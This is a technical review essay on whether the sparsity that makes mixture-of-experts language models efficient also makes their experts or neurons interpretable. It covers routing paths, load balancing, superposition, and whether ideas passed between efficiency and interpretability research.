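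Wang and colleagues also show, for a simplified load-balancing loss, that training pushes the router to ignore any direction that all tokens share, because relying on it would send every token to the same experts. Load balancing therefore also affects which properties of the text the router can respond to.

*The Illusion of Specialization*, another paper from 2026, describes a "standing committee" of experts that mixture models use for every subject. According to Wang and colleagues, several studies have found that a small group of experts receives most of the routing weight in every domain, while the use of other experts depends more on the subject. Experts that serve every domain are unlikely to have a single meaning, even when routing is very sparse.

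Herbst and colleagues suggest that extreme sparsity may lead to full monosemanticity, but it didn't in Ternovtsii and Bilak's model, which is near that extreme. The model uses 12 of 1,024 one-neuron experts per layer for each token, or about 1.2%, which makes it five times sparser than Qwen3-30B-A3B. Counting by hand, Ternovtsii and Bilak found only about 15% of its experts clearly monosemantic. Such a small model is a hard test of the suggestion, though.

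### Routes through several layers

Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, accept that individual experts are polysemantic and argue that researchers should interpret paths instead. A path is the sequence of experts that a token uses in successive layers.

Their argument starts from how little of a token's vector the router can use. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the vector has 2,048 dimensions, but the router only multiplies it by 128 sets of weights, one per expert. The vector therefore splits exactly into two parts at right angles:

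$$h = h^{\text{vis}} + h^{\text{blind}}$$

The visible part lies within the span of the router's weights, which has at most 128 dimensions. The blind part doesn't affect which experts the router chooses in that layer, but the chosen experts still process it.

Ye and colleagues trained probes on both parts in six mixture models. Probes on the visible part predicted the current layer's highest-scoring expert with about 99% accuracy, but the next layer's with only about 35%. Probes on the blind part predicted the next layer's expert with 65% to 75% accuracy. So each layer's router relies on different information, much of which the previous router couldn't use. Coarse decisions based on different information can combine into a fine one, just as a series of yes-or-no questions can identify one object among thousands.

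The probes also recovered a token's language, identity and position mainly from the blind part. Ye and colleagues conclude that routing largely bypasses these surface properties in the middle layers. But the blind part is much larger, with at least 1,920 dimensions in Qwen3, so it would probably contain more of almost any property. A comparison with 128 random dimensions would show how much the router leaves out.

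They ran about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish text through gpt-oss-20b and recorded each token's route, meaning its top expert in each of layers 8 to 16. Tokens with identical routes often had similar meanings. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words for it, and another contained "cholesterol", "sugar", the Spanish word for fat and the Chinese word for blood lipids. In Qwen3, colons followed visibly different routes depending on whether they introduced a list, separated hours from minutes or marked a type in Python code.

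Ye and colleagues sorted the visible parts of tokens into 32 clusters at each layer, then grouped tokens that shared a cluster at every layer from 8 to 16. They did the same with the blind parts and the whole vectors. This quantitative test is narrower than the title implies, because it didn't score exact routes or compare them with single experts. At least 95% of the groups of each kind passed an automated interpretability check, but the groups based on the visible part were more varied. Ten tokens from one of these groups included 4.3 different tokens on average, compared with 1.4 for the whole vector and 1.1 for the blind part.

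The visible part thus groups different words with related meanings, while the blind part mostly groups repetitions of the same word. But this difference doesn't show that routes are more monosemantic than other equally fine divisions of the model's vectors, because groups of all three kinds were almost equally interpretable.

Routes divide tokens very finely. With 32 experts in each of nine layers, there are $32^9$, or about 35 trillion, possible routes, millions of times the number of tokens in the sample. Tokens that share a route probably have similar vectors at all nine layers, as Wang and colleagues' result would suggest, so it isn't surprising that they have similar meanings. Ye and colleagues report thousands of coherent groups, but they don't report what share of tokens belongs to one.

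The idea fits Boix-Adsera and Rigollet's proof, in which small experts help because they can form more combinations. If meaning also lies in combinations, a mixture could predict well and be partly readable without any expert having a single meaning. But a researcher couldn't inspect 35 trillion routes one by one, and removing a concept by deleting its route would be difficult because every expert on it is also part of many other routes. Ye and colleagues suggest changing the visible part of a token's vector to steer the token onto a different route, but they haven't tested this.

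The study also doesn't link interpretable routes to sparser routing. All six of its mixture models use between 6% and 13% of their routed experts per token, and it tests the meaning of paths only in gpt-oss-20b, one of the two least sparse models.

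## Is the sparsity that saves compute the same sparsity that makes units readable?

The two kinds of sparsity are only partly the same. An efficient mixture lowers the share of tokens on which each neuron runs, but it still runs thousands of neurons for every token. A sparse autoencoder also keeps the number of units active on each token low. In addition, training on prediction loss does not specifically push a unit toward a single meaning, however rarely the unit runs.

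### The argument and its premises

Spelled out, the argument for the strong claim runs as follows:

1. Smaller experts lower the loss for the same compute.
2. Smaller experts make a model's units sparser.
3. Sparser units are more monosemantic.
4. So the change that lowers the loss also makes units more monosemantic.

The evidence that smaller experts help comes from experiments that vary granularity while holding routing sparsity fixed. Shrinking the experts lowers the loss up to an optimal granularity.

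Smaller experts don't necessarily make units sparser. A layer that activates 16 of 256 small experts instead of 2 of 32 larger ones still runs a sixteenth of its neurons for each token. The only change is that the router switches neurons on and off in smaller blocks.

The idea that sparser units are more monosemantic comes from work on activation sparsity. Sparse autoencoders push individual coefficients to zero, and MoE-X gained most of its readability from ReLU, which zeroes individual neurons inside the chosen experts. So "sparser" means different things in the second and third premises, which makes the argument as stated invalid.

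A better version starts from routing sparsity. Tian and colleagues found that using a smaller fraction of the experts lowers the loss by more than shrinking them does. Sparser routing also means that each neuron runs on fewer tokens, which leaves it fewer occasions to respond to unrelated things. This version uses one meaning of "sparse" throughout, but it covers only one of the two quantities in this identity:

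$$\text{units active per token} = \text{total units} \times \text{share of tokens on which an average unit is active}$$

The share of tokens on which a unit is active limits how narrow its meaning can be. A unit active on 6% of tokens can't respond only to something that occurs on 0.1% of them. The number of units active per token determines how many a researcher has to consider together to explain what the layer did. Sparser routing at fixed compute adds units, which lowers the share of tokens on which each is active. It leaves the number active per token unchanged, because that number largely determines the compute.

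### Counting the active neurons in one layer

Qwen3-30B-A3B runs 8 of 128 experts per layer. According to *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026), it has 30.5 billion total and 3.3 billion active parameters, and these figures give a check on the width of an expert. The 27.2 billion parameters that a token leaves unused belong to 120 idle experts in each of 48 layers. Each expert has three matrices, and the token vector has 2,048 dimensions, so the width is

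$$\frac{27.2 \times 10^9}{48 \times 120 \times 3 \times 2{,}048} \approx 769$$

This matches the actual width of 768, given the rounding. The model therefore runs 8 × 768 = 6,144 neurons per layer for each token, or about 295,000 across all layers. A conventional dense layer for vectors of this size would have 8,192 neurons, so a researcher looking at one token has three-quarters as many active neurons to examine.

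Nearly all 6,144 activations are non-zero, but many are close to zero. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) measured how many activations a model can do without. For each token, they kept just enough of the largest activations to make up a chosen fraction of the total magnitude, and set the rest to zero. A model's "critical sparsity" is the largest share of zeros at which it keeps at least 99% of its performance.

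They found that the experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B tolerate having about as many activations set to zero as dense models do, or somewhat more. LLaDA-8B, a diffusion-based language model, tolerated more zeros than Llama models of its size, averaging 68% and reaching 83% on its best task. If Qwen3's experts could lose 83% of their activations, about 1,000 neurons per layer would remain active. Leaving only 100 would require removing more than 98%.

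A sparse autoencoder typically uses about a hundred features per token. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection of autoencoders for Qwen models, includes two sets for this model. One uses 50 of about 33,000 features per token, and the other uses 100 of about 131,000.

| Layer or dictionary | Units | Active per token | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, experts' neurons | 98,304 | 6,144 | 6.25% |
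| MoE-X, chess model | 16,384 | about 166 | 1.0% |
| PEER | 1,048,576 | at most 128 | 0.01% |
| Autoencoder for Qwen3, smaller | 32,768 | 50 | 0.15% |
| Autoencoder for Qwen3, larger | 131,072 | 100 | 0.08% |

PEER is close to the autoencoders in both the number and the share of active units, while Qwen3 is far from them in both. MoE-X, which was deliberately made sparse, is close to them only in the number.

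The share of experts in use can also fall while the number of active neurons rises. *What Broke & Why* (2026) lists a newer and much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which uses 10 of 512 routed experts plus one shared expert. Each expert is about 1,024 neurons wide, so the model runs about 11,300 neurons per layer for each token. The share of experts has fallen from 6.25% to about 2%, while active neurons have nearly doubled.

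PEER's prediction loss kept improving as the number of active experts rose to 512, the most tested. An engineer would stop adding active units when the gain no longer justified the compute and memory, and that number might be far from the 50 or 100 that interpretability researchers choose.

A low count doesn't make units meaningful either. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments with autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. PEER scored low in the chess comparison despite its tiny count, although that comparison had other problems.

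### How routing separates features

The case for the strong claim rests on the way routing limits interference between features. Features handled by different experts can interfere with each other inside the layer only when both experts run on the same token, whereas in a dense layer every neuron runs on every token.

If a router chose experts at random, any particular pair of experts in Qwen3 would run together on 0.34% of tokens. Two features inside the same expert would share all of that expert's tokens, or 6.25% of the total. In Mixtral, which uses 2 of 8 experts, a pair would run together on 3.6% of tokens. Real routers choose some pairs far more often than chance, but a mixture with many experts has more opportunity to keep features apart.

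Chaudhari and colleagues describe this as replacing compression with selection. A feature competes for space only with other features routed to the same expert, which reduces the pressure to pack features together.

Measurements of Qwen3 are consistent with this. In the three layers that Zhuo and colleagues analyzed, 38% to 41% of expert pairs had no autoencoder feature that both experts dominated. On average, about half of the features that an expert dominated were dominated by that expert alone.

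This separation ends at the layer's output, because all the experts add their results to the same 2,048-dimensional vector. The largest contributor to a feature in layer 30 supplies only about half of the positive contributions, so one expert's output often contains only part of the feature.

Finer experts also bring a complication that coarse ones don't. Chaudhari and colleagues show that when the router selects a single expert per token, the inputs sent to each expert form a convex cone, so any positive mixture of two inputs that go to an expert goes there too. The inputs may be varied, but they occupy one connected region. When each token uses several experts, an expert's inputs form a union of such cones, which generally isn't convex.

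For example, suppose a property $x$ is positive in formal text and negative in informal text, and three experts have router scores of $x$, $0$ and $-x$. If the router picks one expert, formal text goes to the expert scoring $x$, informal text goes to the one scoring $-x$, and the expert scoring zero never runs. If the router picks two, the expert scoring zero comes second in both cases, so it processes both kinds of text. Raising granularity at a fixed routing sparsity improves efficiency, but it also increases the number of experts per token, which makes it less likely that each expert handles a single, simple region of inputs.

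### Two units can encode three concepts

A unit that is rarely active can still have more than one meaning, because a model can also use combinations of units to represent things. In an example from the comments on *Interpretable by Construction*, one unit means "dog" when active alone, another means "cat" when active alone, and the two together mean "bird".

This code works well for the model. Write $a$ and $b$ for the two activations. Suppose that $(10, 0)$ means dog, $(0, 10)$ means cat and $(10, 10)$ means bird. Neurons in a later layer can recover all three:

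$$\text{dog} = \text{ReLU}(a - b), \qquad \text{cat} = \text{ReLU}(b - a), \qquad \text{bird} = \text{ReLU}(a + b - 10)$$

Each expression gives 10 for its own concept and 0 for the other two. The model makes a mistake only when a dog and a cat occur together, because the expressions then indicate a bird. If each occurs independently on 1% of tokens, this happens on one token in ten thousand. In exchange, the model can use a third unit for something else. A researcher who inspected the two units one at a time would find "dog or bird" and "cat or bird", or would miss the bird if it was rare.

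This code has the same training loss as one with three dedicated units, apart from the effects of the rare mistakes and the value of the freed unit. The commenter argued that a model can always lower its prediction loss by encoding more concepts in such combinations. One suggested remedy was to train the units towards a fixed target, as in an ordinary autoencoder, or to imitate the predictions of a larger model. Another was to stop lowering the prediction loss at a chosen level and use the remaining freedom to make the units sparser. The commenter added that one might then just as well train transcoders, sparse networks that imitate a layer of an existing model.

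A fixed target weakens the incentive for combined codes but doesn't rule them out, since an autoencoder with too few features also gains from reusing them. Shi, Li and colleagues note that autoencoders can also have the opposite fault, splitting one feature of a network into several.

The project's author accepted the objection. The model allows up to 12 experts per layer for each token, which leaves room for combined meanings, and the author suggested lowering that limit to see how much performance suffers. The author's proposed check on pairs of experts assumes that if A and B have separate meanings, their activations should be close to independent:

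$$P(A \text{ and } B) \approx P(A)\,P(B)$$

Suppose A is active on 2% of tokens and B on 3%. If they were independent, both would be active on 0.06% of tokens. But if the true figure is 1%, the pair may be carrying a third concept. Related concepts also occur together, so the test can only flag suspicious pairs. A researcher would then have to read the passages where both are active to see whether they are about dogs and cats or about birds.

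Whether this is practical depends on the number of active units. With 12 active experts, each token produces 66 pairs of active units per layer. With PEER's 128, it produces 8,128, and with the 6,144 neurons in a layer of Qwen3, nearly 19 million. Codes that combine three or more units would multiply these numbers again. The number of active units therefore matters, as well as how rarely each one runs.

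The author describes the project as a bet and doesn't report any results from the test. The project has yet to show what each expert computes, which is different from knowing which texts activate it. It also has yet to show causal faithfulness, meaning that an expert's learned function explains its effect on the model's behaviour. A match between experts and topics can't establish this. The author won't be confident about scaling until the design works in a model with at least 8 billion parameters.

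### Equal use and unequal concepts

Load balancing is a separate source of pressure, as the uniformity loss is in Monet. The standard balancing term, which Chaudhari and colleagues used in some of their experiments, multiplies two measures of each expert's use and adds up the products:

$$\alpha N \left( f_1 P_1 + f_2 P_2 + \dots + f_N P_N \right)$$

For expert $e$, $f_e$ is the share of inputs it receives, and $P_e$ is the router's average probability for it. $N$ is the number of experts, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the term, which Chaudhari and colleagues set to 0.01. When all experts are used equally, the sum multiplied by $N$ is 1, and uneven use raises it.

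Concepts don't occur equally often. Word frequencies in natural language roughly follow a power law in which the $k$-th most common word occurs $1/k$ times as often as the most common one. Suppose a layer has 128 experts, text contains 128 concepts with frequencies of this kind, and each token involves one concept and uses one expert. The most common concept occurs on 18.4% of tokens and the rarest on 0.14%. With one expert per concept and a confident router, the sum multiplied by $N$ would be about 7.1 instead of 1. At $\alpha = 0.01$, this adds about 0.06 to the training objective. For comparison, the 2024 scaling law predicts that cutting experts to a quarter of their size lowers the loss by 0.07 in a model with 1 billion active parameters.

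Perfect balance would give every expert 0.78% of tokens. The most common concept would need nearly 24 experts, and the 23 most common concepts together would take up about 88. The other 105 concepts would have to share the remaining 40 experts, an average of between two and three concepts per expert. Splitting a common concept over several experts does little harm to readability, since each can still have one meaning, but merging rare concepts makes experts polysemantic.

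Subjects in layer 30 of Qwen3 are distributed somewhat like this. Zhuo and colleagues had a language model label all 128 experts and group the labels into domains. Computing had 28 experts and mathematics and reasoning had 20, while art appeared in only one label, for an expert that also handles animals. Another expert's label combined coding algorithms with musculoskeletal fitness. One of that expert's features responds only to the "less than or equal" sign in a binary search, and others are about exercise and health.

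Zhuo and colleagues suggest that the uneven allocation reflects the training data, which is not public for Qwen3. They don't test whether load balancing causes it. The two explanations are compatible, because a balanced router has to assign experts to each subject roughly in proportion to its share of the tokens.

Smaller experts relieve this pressure, which counts in favour of the strong claim. With 1,024 experts in the example, an equal share would be 0.098% of tokens, less than the rarest concept accounts for, so no concepts would have to merge. But the example has only 128 concepts, while natural language has a far longer tail of rare ones. Any concept that accounts for less than an equal share of tokens would still have to be merged with others or go without an expert. In PEER, which has a million experts, that threshold is very low. Its query normalisation evened out the use of experts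 and slightly lowered perplexity, so at least in that design, more balanced use did not hurt performance.

### Superposition can lower the loss

The strong claim also assumes that nothing else about better prediction favours overlapping features. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) argue that superposition is part of why larger language models predict better.

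The experiments used a toy model similar to Elhage and colleagues', which compresses $n$ features into $m$ dimensions and reconstructs them. The amount of superposition was controlled through weight decay, a training rule that normally shrinks weights. Reversing the rule for short feature vectors, so that they grew instead, made the network represent more features, with more overlap between them. At the same width, networks with stronger superposition had lower losses.

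Without overlap, the network can store only the $m$ most common features, and its loss comes from the ones it leaves out. If feature $i$ occurs with probability $p_i$, the loss in their setup is

$$L = \frac{4}{3}\sum_{i=m+1}^{n} p_i$$

If the frequencies of 1,000 features fall as $1/i$, a 100-dimensional network that represents one feature per dimension leaves out features that account for 31% of all occurrences. Doubling its width reduces the loss by only 30%. With strong superposition, the network represents every feature, and its loss comes from interference. When many vectors in $m$ dimensions are arranged to overlap as little as possible, their overlaps are about $\sqrt{1/m}$. The loss depends on the squared overlaps, so it falls as $1/m$, and doubling the width halves it.

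Overlap does little harm when features are rare because a non-linear layer can filter out weak interference. Shi, Li and colleagues give exact results for two features stored in one dimension. As the features become rarer, a ReLU decoder recovers almost all of their variance, while the best linear decoder leaves at least half of it unexplained.

Liu, Liu and Gore then examined the output head, the matrix that turns the final vector into a score for every token, in four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature. A vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens has to fit into at most a few thousand dimensions, so the tokens' vectors must overlap. Their average squared overlap fell roughly as $1/m$. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as $1/m^{0.91}$, close to the toy model's prediction.

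The evidence for language models is a matching exponent. Liu, Liu and Gore didn't vary the amount of superposition in a language model and measure the loss. The output head also shows how a model represents tokens, not how earlier layers represent abstract concepts. They acknowledge that these layers also add to the loss, and explain the match by supposing that this part of the loss falls at a similar rate because wider models are usually deeper too.

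For mixtures, the result applies most directly to the token vector, which all experts share and which doesn't widen as experts are added. In Qwen3, each layer's 98,304 expert neurons read from and write to a vector of 2,048 dimensions, so sparser routing gives features no extra room there. If Liu, Liu and Gore are right, that vector will stay crowded in models that predict well.

However, a crowded vector doesn't force the neurons to be polysemantic, because a neuron can respond to just one of many overlapping features, as in the encoder of a sparse autoencoder. The finding therefore doesn't settle whether the neurons inside experts could each have one meaning. It does undermine the general idea that better prediction goes with less superposition, as do the toy mixture experiments of Chaudhari and colleagues, in which the dense network had both the most superposition and the lowest loss.

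Liu, Liu and Gore recommend encouraging superposition so that smaller models can match larger ones. They cite nGPT, an architecture that keeps its vectors at unit length and trains faster. They interpret the faster training as an effect of stronger superposition. Following their advice would save compute by packing features more tightly, but an interpretability researcher would want to spread them out.

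## Which goal drove each design, and did ideas pass between the two fields?

Efficiency drove most of these designs. The main exceptions are Monet and MoE-X, whose designers wanted readable units, but even these consist largely of parts first developed to save computation. If two groups with different goals had independently reached the same architecture, that would be good evidence that the goals coincide. The resemblance between PEER and Monet is weaker evidence, because Monet's designers started from PEER.

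### Aims, measurements and training objectives

Lample and colleagues designed their product-key memory to give a model much more capacity for almost no extra computation. They measured perplexity, processing speed and the share of the memory that the model used. Among their largest models, a 12-layer transformer with one memory layer had a perplexity of 13.7 and ran about twice as fast as a 24-layer transformer without one, which had a perplexity of 14.0.

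Krajewski and colleagues begin with how many GPU-hours training takes and how much carbon it emits. They estimate that the best mixture-of-experts model trained with $10^{20}$ FLOPs matches a dense model trained with 20 times as much compute, and that this ratio exceeds 40 above $10^{25}$ FLOPs.

He gives two reasons for PEER's huge number of experts. One is efficient scaling. Under the granularity law, more total parameters and higher granularity both lower the loss, while the active parameters largely determine the compute needed. Increasing the first two while limiting active parameters leads to many small experts.

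The other reason He gives is lifelong learning, in which a model keeps training on new data indefinitely. Freezing the old experts and adding new ones could keep new training from overwriting old knowledge. He tests only the scaling argument.

Neither reason concerns readability. He cites two studies of how feed-forward layers store facts, but nothing on superposition or on dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders. He also passes over an earlier design with tens of thousands of experts, Mixture of Word Experts, partly because its routing follows a fixed rule and learned routers perform better. With a fixed rule, though, a researcher would know in advance when each expert runs.

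Park and colleagues start from polysemantic neurons, which they say make it harder to align models with human values and prevent toxic output. Yang and colleagues, who designed MoE-X, start from the same problem. They wanted a very wide layer with few active neurons, and chose a mixture of experts because training such a layer directly would take too much compute. They therefore pursued efficiency in order to make the model readable.

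Oldfield and colleagues proposed another design from the interpretability side, the multilinear mixture, in *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024). They factorise the experts' weights, storing them as products of smaller pieces, so that the model can have enough experts for each to specialise. Park and colleagues object that the number of parameters still grows in proportion to the number of experts.

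The hardest design to classify comes from Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMoE*, who pursued specialised experts for the sake of performance.

| Design | Stated aim | Main measurements | Driving goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product-key memory (2019) | More capacity for little computation | Perplexity, speed, use of the memory | Efficiency |
| Granularity law (2024) | Cheaper training | Loss for a given size, dataset and compute | Efficiency |
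| DeepSeekMoE (2024) | Specialised experts, for better performance | Loss, benchmarks, loss with experts disabled | Efficiency, through specialisation |
| PEER (2024) | Efficient scaling and lifelong learning | Perplexity at fixed compute, use of the experts | Efficiency |
| Multilinear mixture (2024) | Many specialised experts | Specialisation of the experts | Readability |
| Monet (2025) | Experts with one meaning each | Benchmarks, example experts, effects of removing experts | Readability |
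| MoE-X (2025) | Readable neurons at competitive performance | Loss, chess scores, automated descriptions of neurons | Readability |

The training objectives divide the designs in much the same way as the papers' introductions, which are written partly to persuade. Product-key memory, PEER and DeepSeekMoE encourage only more even use of their units, through query normalisation or a balancing loss. Monet and MoE-X also balance the load, but each adds a second pressure that prediction doesn't require. Monet's ambiguity loss encourages the router to concentrate on one expert, and MoE-X's router favours experts with few active neurons. Neither pressure directly rewards a unit for having a single meaning.

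### Specialisation as a route to performance

The stated goal of DeepSeekMoE sounds much like monosemanticity. Dai and colleagues want each expert to acquire "non-overlapping and focused knowledge", and they describe two obstacles. The first is knowledge hybridity, which arises because each of only 8 or 16 experts receives tokens on very different subjects and has to store unrelated kinds of knowledge. The second is knowledge redundancy, which means that different experts store the same knowledge. DeepSeekMoE uses small experts to address hybridity and shared experts to reduce redundancy.

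DeepSeekMoE objects to hybridity and redundancy because they hurt performance. An expert can't easily use very different kinds of knowledge at once, and duplicated knowledge wastes parameters. The paper measures success against a dense model with the same total parameters, all of them active, which it treats as the upper limit for a mixture-of-experts model. Its small model nearly reached that limit, with a loss of 1.808 against the dense model's 1.806.

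Dai and colleagues put speed and accuracy ahead of smaller experts and more even use of experts when these aims conflicted. In their 16-billion-parameter model, they made experts no smaller than a quarter of the standard size because smaller ones could run less efficiently. They also made the balancing loss a tenth as strong as in their smaller model because they had found that a stronger one lowered performance.

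Dai and colleagues tested specialisation in three ways, and all three measure loss:

- They blocked each token's highest-scoring experts and let the router choose from the rest. The loss rose faster than in a larger mixture that had started with the same loss but had coarser experts.
- They disabled the shared expert and ran one more routed expert in its place. The loss rose from 1.808 to 2.414.
- They reduced the number of routed experts per token. With four instead of seven, the loss was about the same as that of a coarse mixture with the same total parameters.

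These results suggest that the experts duplicate each other less, but don't show what any expert responds to. Lasy and colleagues found an expert in another model that responds both to herbs and spices and to C++ directives. An expert like that could be just as hard to replace as one with a single subject. So "specialisation" in DeepSeekMoE means that experts do different work from one another, while monosemanticity requires each expert to have a single subject.

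The presence of a part in a model is poor evidence of its designers' motives, because engineers can build the same part for different reasons. Dai and colleagues used shared experts to reduce redundancy, but they credit an earlier version to Rajbhandari and colleagues (2022), who they say arrived at it from an engineering perspective.

### What Monet and MoE-X borrowed

Park and colleagues and Yang and colleagues openly acknowledge their sources. The table lists the main ones.

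| Design | Part | Earlier source | Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monet | Product keys | Product-key memory and PEER | Efficiency |
| Monet | Computing every expert for every token | Earlier mixtures with dense routing | Efficiency |
| Monet | Selection using statistics from a whole batch | BatchTopK, a type of sparse autoencoder | Interpretability |
| MoE-X | Treating a mixture as one wide layer | Liu and colleagues | Efficiency |
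| MoE-X | Experts with ReLU | Studies of activation sparsity | Mainly efficiency |
| MoE-X | Starting from trained dense weights | Work on upcycling | Efficiency |
| MoE-X | Chess scores | Karvonen and colleagues | Interpretability |

Product keys have spread the furthest. They come from product quantization, a method for searching large databases by splitting vectors into pieces and replacing the pieces with compact codes. Lample and colleagues adapted it to search a network's keys exactly instead of approximately. Berges and colleagues took the method directly from them, as did Xu Owen He, who attached the keys to neurons instead of stored vectors. In Monet, Park and colleagues then used the two lists of keys to build each expert from two halves. Before Monet, researchers used product keys to search a large pool with less computation.

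Park and colleagues, who designed Monet, also took the idea of knowledge hybridity from DeepSeekMoE, which they cite. They give this mixing of unrelated subjects within one expert as a reason why conventional mixtures aren't monosemantic enough. Dai and colleagues wanted to avoid the mixing because it wastes capacity, whereas Park and colleagues wanted to avoid it because it makes experts hard to interpret. The two fields come closest to sharing a goal here, and both use more and smaller experts to address the problem. The scaling experiments found that this lowers the loss up to a point. It is less clear whether it also removes the mixing, since Lasy and colleagues found unrelated features within single experts of OLMoE, which has 64 experts per layer.

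Other researchers had studied the zeros that ReLU produces mainly because a computer can skip them to save computation. Yang and colleagues instead used ReLU in MoE-X because they expected neurons that are active less often to have clearer meanings. ReLU accounted for most of MoE-X's gain in reconstruction on chess.

Some similarities come from a shared source. In 2013, Makhzani and Frey described the k-sparse autoencoder, which keeps only the $k$ largest values in its hidden layer. Lample and colleagues compare their memory layer to it, and Yang and colleagues cite it for one of their methods of making neurons sparse. Lample and colleagues also mention winner-take-all autoencoders, which use batch statistics to choose active units. That idea therefore appeared in the efficiency literature five years before Monet took it from BatchTopK.

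Researchers were also interested in what experts do before the two fields divided. In *Learning Factored Representations in a Deep Mixture of Experts*, Eigen, Ranzato and Sutskever (2013) stacked two layers of experts to enlarge the network while keeping computation low. When they trained it on images of handwritten digits placed at random positions, the first-layer experts came to specialise in where the digit was, and the second-layer experts in which digit it was. The abstract gives no sign of a trade-off between efficiency and specialisation, but digits and positions are far easier to separate than the subjects of ordinary text.

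### What the 2022 paper expected of mixtures

Elhage and colleagues brought mixtures into the discussion of superposition in a 2022 paper, well before Monet. They saw three ways to deal with superposition: build models without it, find the overlapping features in a finished model, or change the model just enough to make the features easier to find afterwards. Monet and MoE-X take the first approach, and sparse autoencoders take the second. Zhuo and colleagues' use of autoencoders on a mixture resembles the third, except that nobody built that mixture to make its features easier to find.

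Elhage and colleagues discussed mixtures of experts under the first route. They noted that a penalty on a toy model's hidden activations easily removes superposition but raises the loss. For real language models, they expected a large increase in loss unless the model could have more neurons without more computation, which a mixture offers.

They said this did not strengthen the case for using mixtures to improve capabilities, since researchers had already studied mixtures thoroughly. They added that superposition might explain why mixtures had been less effective than people first expected. On their account, a dense model already gets some of the benefit of extra neurons by overlapping its features, so a mixture that supplies real extra neurons gains less than one would expect from the number of neurons.

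That remark is now out of date in one respect, because mixture-of-experts designs have since become standard among large open-weight models. The prediction about superposition has held up better, at least in the toy models of Chaudhari and colleagues.

Park et al. and Yang et al. both cite the 2022 paper as the source of the superposition hypothesis. Interpretability research therefore motivated both designs, though most of their techniques came from efficiency research.

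### Borrowing by efficiency researchers

There is little evidence that interpretability research influenced efficiency designs. Efficiency papers cite studies of how trained networks work, especially one by Geva and colleagues that describes feed-forward layers as key-value memories. *Ultra-Sparse Memory Network* uses that description to write attention, feed-forward and memory layers in the same form. *Mixture of A Million Experts* cites the study for the claim that feed-forward layers store facts. Both papers use the study as background, and their methods come from product-key memory, which predates it.

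Damai Dai and Zhifang Sui co-wrote both DeepSeekMoE and the earlier *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, a study of how individual neurons store facts. DeepSeekMoE cites that study to explain why its model does well on tests that depend on knowledge, but doesn't credit it for the decision to split experts. The study may still have influenced that decision, since the idea that knowledge sits in separable places in a feed-forward layer fits well with splitting experts.

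A clearer candidate is *Superposition in Transformers* (2025), which presents a new way of building mixtures of experts. It cites Elhage and colleagues' paper and the two 2023 papers that introduced sparse autoencoders for language models. These citations show that interpretability work reached someone who builds mixtures, but not that a particular design choice depended on it. The paper is also a research proposal rather than a description of a widely used model.

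Liu, Liu and Gore's work is a stronger example of influence between the fields, though it isn't about mixture-of-experts models. Their advice to encourage superposition in small models to improve performance came directly from interpretability, through a toy model like Elhage and colleagues'. Monet and MoE-X, by contrast, were designed to reduce superposition.

### Could readable mixtures speed up capabilities?

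Elhage and colleagues' paper gives some support to the worry that research on interpretable architectures also speeds up capabilities. They want models without superposition that are also competitive, and write that most of the research risk lies in making such models perform well. A researcher who succeeds will have found a network design that predicts well for its compute, which any developer could then adopt without caring about interpretability.

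Monet already contains a small example of how this could happen. Its batch-level selection came from an autoencoder method that improves reconstruction, but Park and colleagues use it to avoid sorting router scores, which GPUs do inefficiently. They report that it shortens training without hurting performance. This step doesn't require readable experts, so engineers could use it in an ordinary mixture-of-experts model. But the time saved is minor, and there is no sign that production models have adopted it.

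The order of publication is the main argument against the worry. Efficiency researchers had product keys in 2019, and they published DeepSeekMoE, the granularity law and PEER in the first seven months of 2024. The interpretability designs came later, with Monet in December 2024 and MoE-X in 2025. Anyone who wanted a million tiny experts for performance could already have read the PEER paper, and efficiency research had also already described the smaller experts that production models use.

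Engineers have also had little reason to copy the later designs, Monet and MoE-X, because their distinctive features haven't clearly improved the models' predictions.

The worry is more serious if the strong claim is true and the same sparsity both lowers the loss and makes units monosemantic. A better way to make units monosemantic would then probably also improve prediction. But the evidence so far suggests that the two kinds of sparsity are largely separate. If so, interpretability researchers can work on activation sparsity without helping engineers much. That would make the research safer in this respect, but it would also give developers less reason to adopt readable models without outside pressure.

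Yang and colleagues don't discuss the question. In their impact statement, they mention misuse and bias as risks and transparency as a benefit, but they don't mention faster progress in capabilities.

Citations can't settle whether ideas passed between the two fields, because they record only the influence that authors choose to acknowledge. When the same people work in both fields, ideas can also pass through conversation or unpublished code. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Dario Amodei co-wrote both the 2022 paper on superposition and a 2020 paper on scaling laws that shaped how companies train large models. Ilya Sutskever co-wrote the 2013 paper on deep mixtures and a 2024 paper on scaling sparse autoencoders. Companies may also omit from public model reports the reasons for a design and the alternatives they tried.

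A citation also can't show what would have happened without the cited work. If an efficiency team did credit an interpretability paper, it might still have found the same idea a month later by trial and error. Interpretability research could also speed up a team that cites none of it, for example by revealing why a model fails and saving months of failed experiments. The published record therefore supports the fairly narrow conclusion that research on readable mixtures didn't introduce the fine-grained designs that engineers now use for efficiency.
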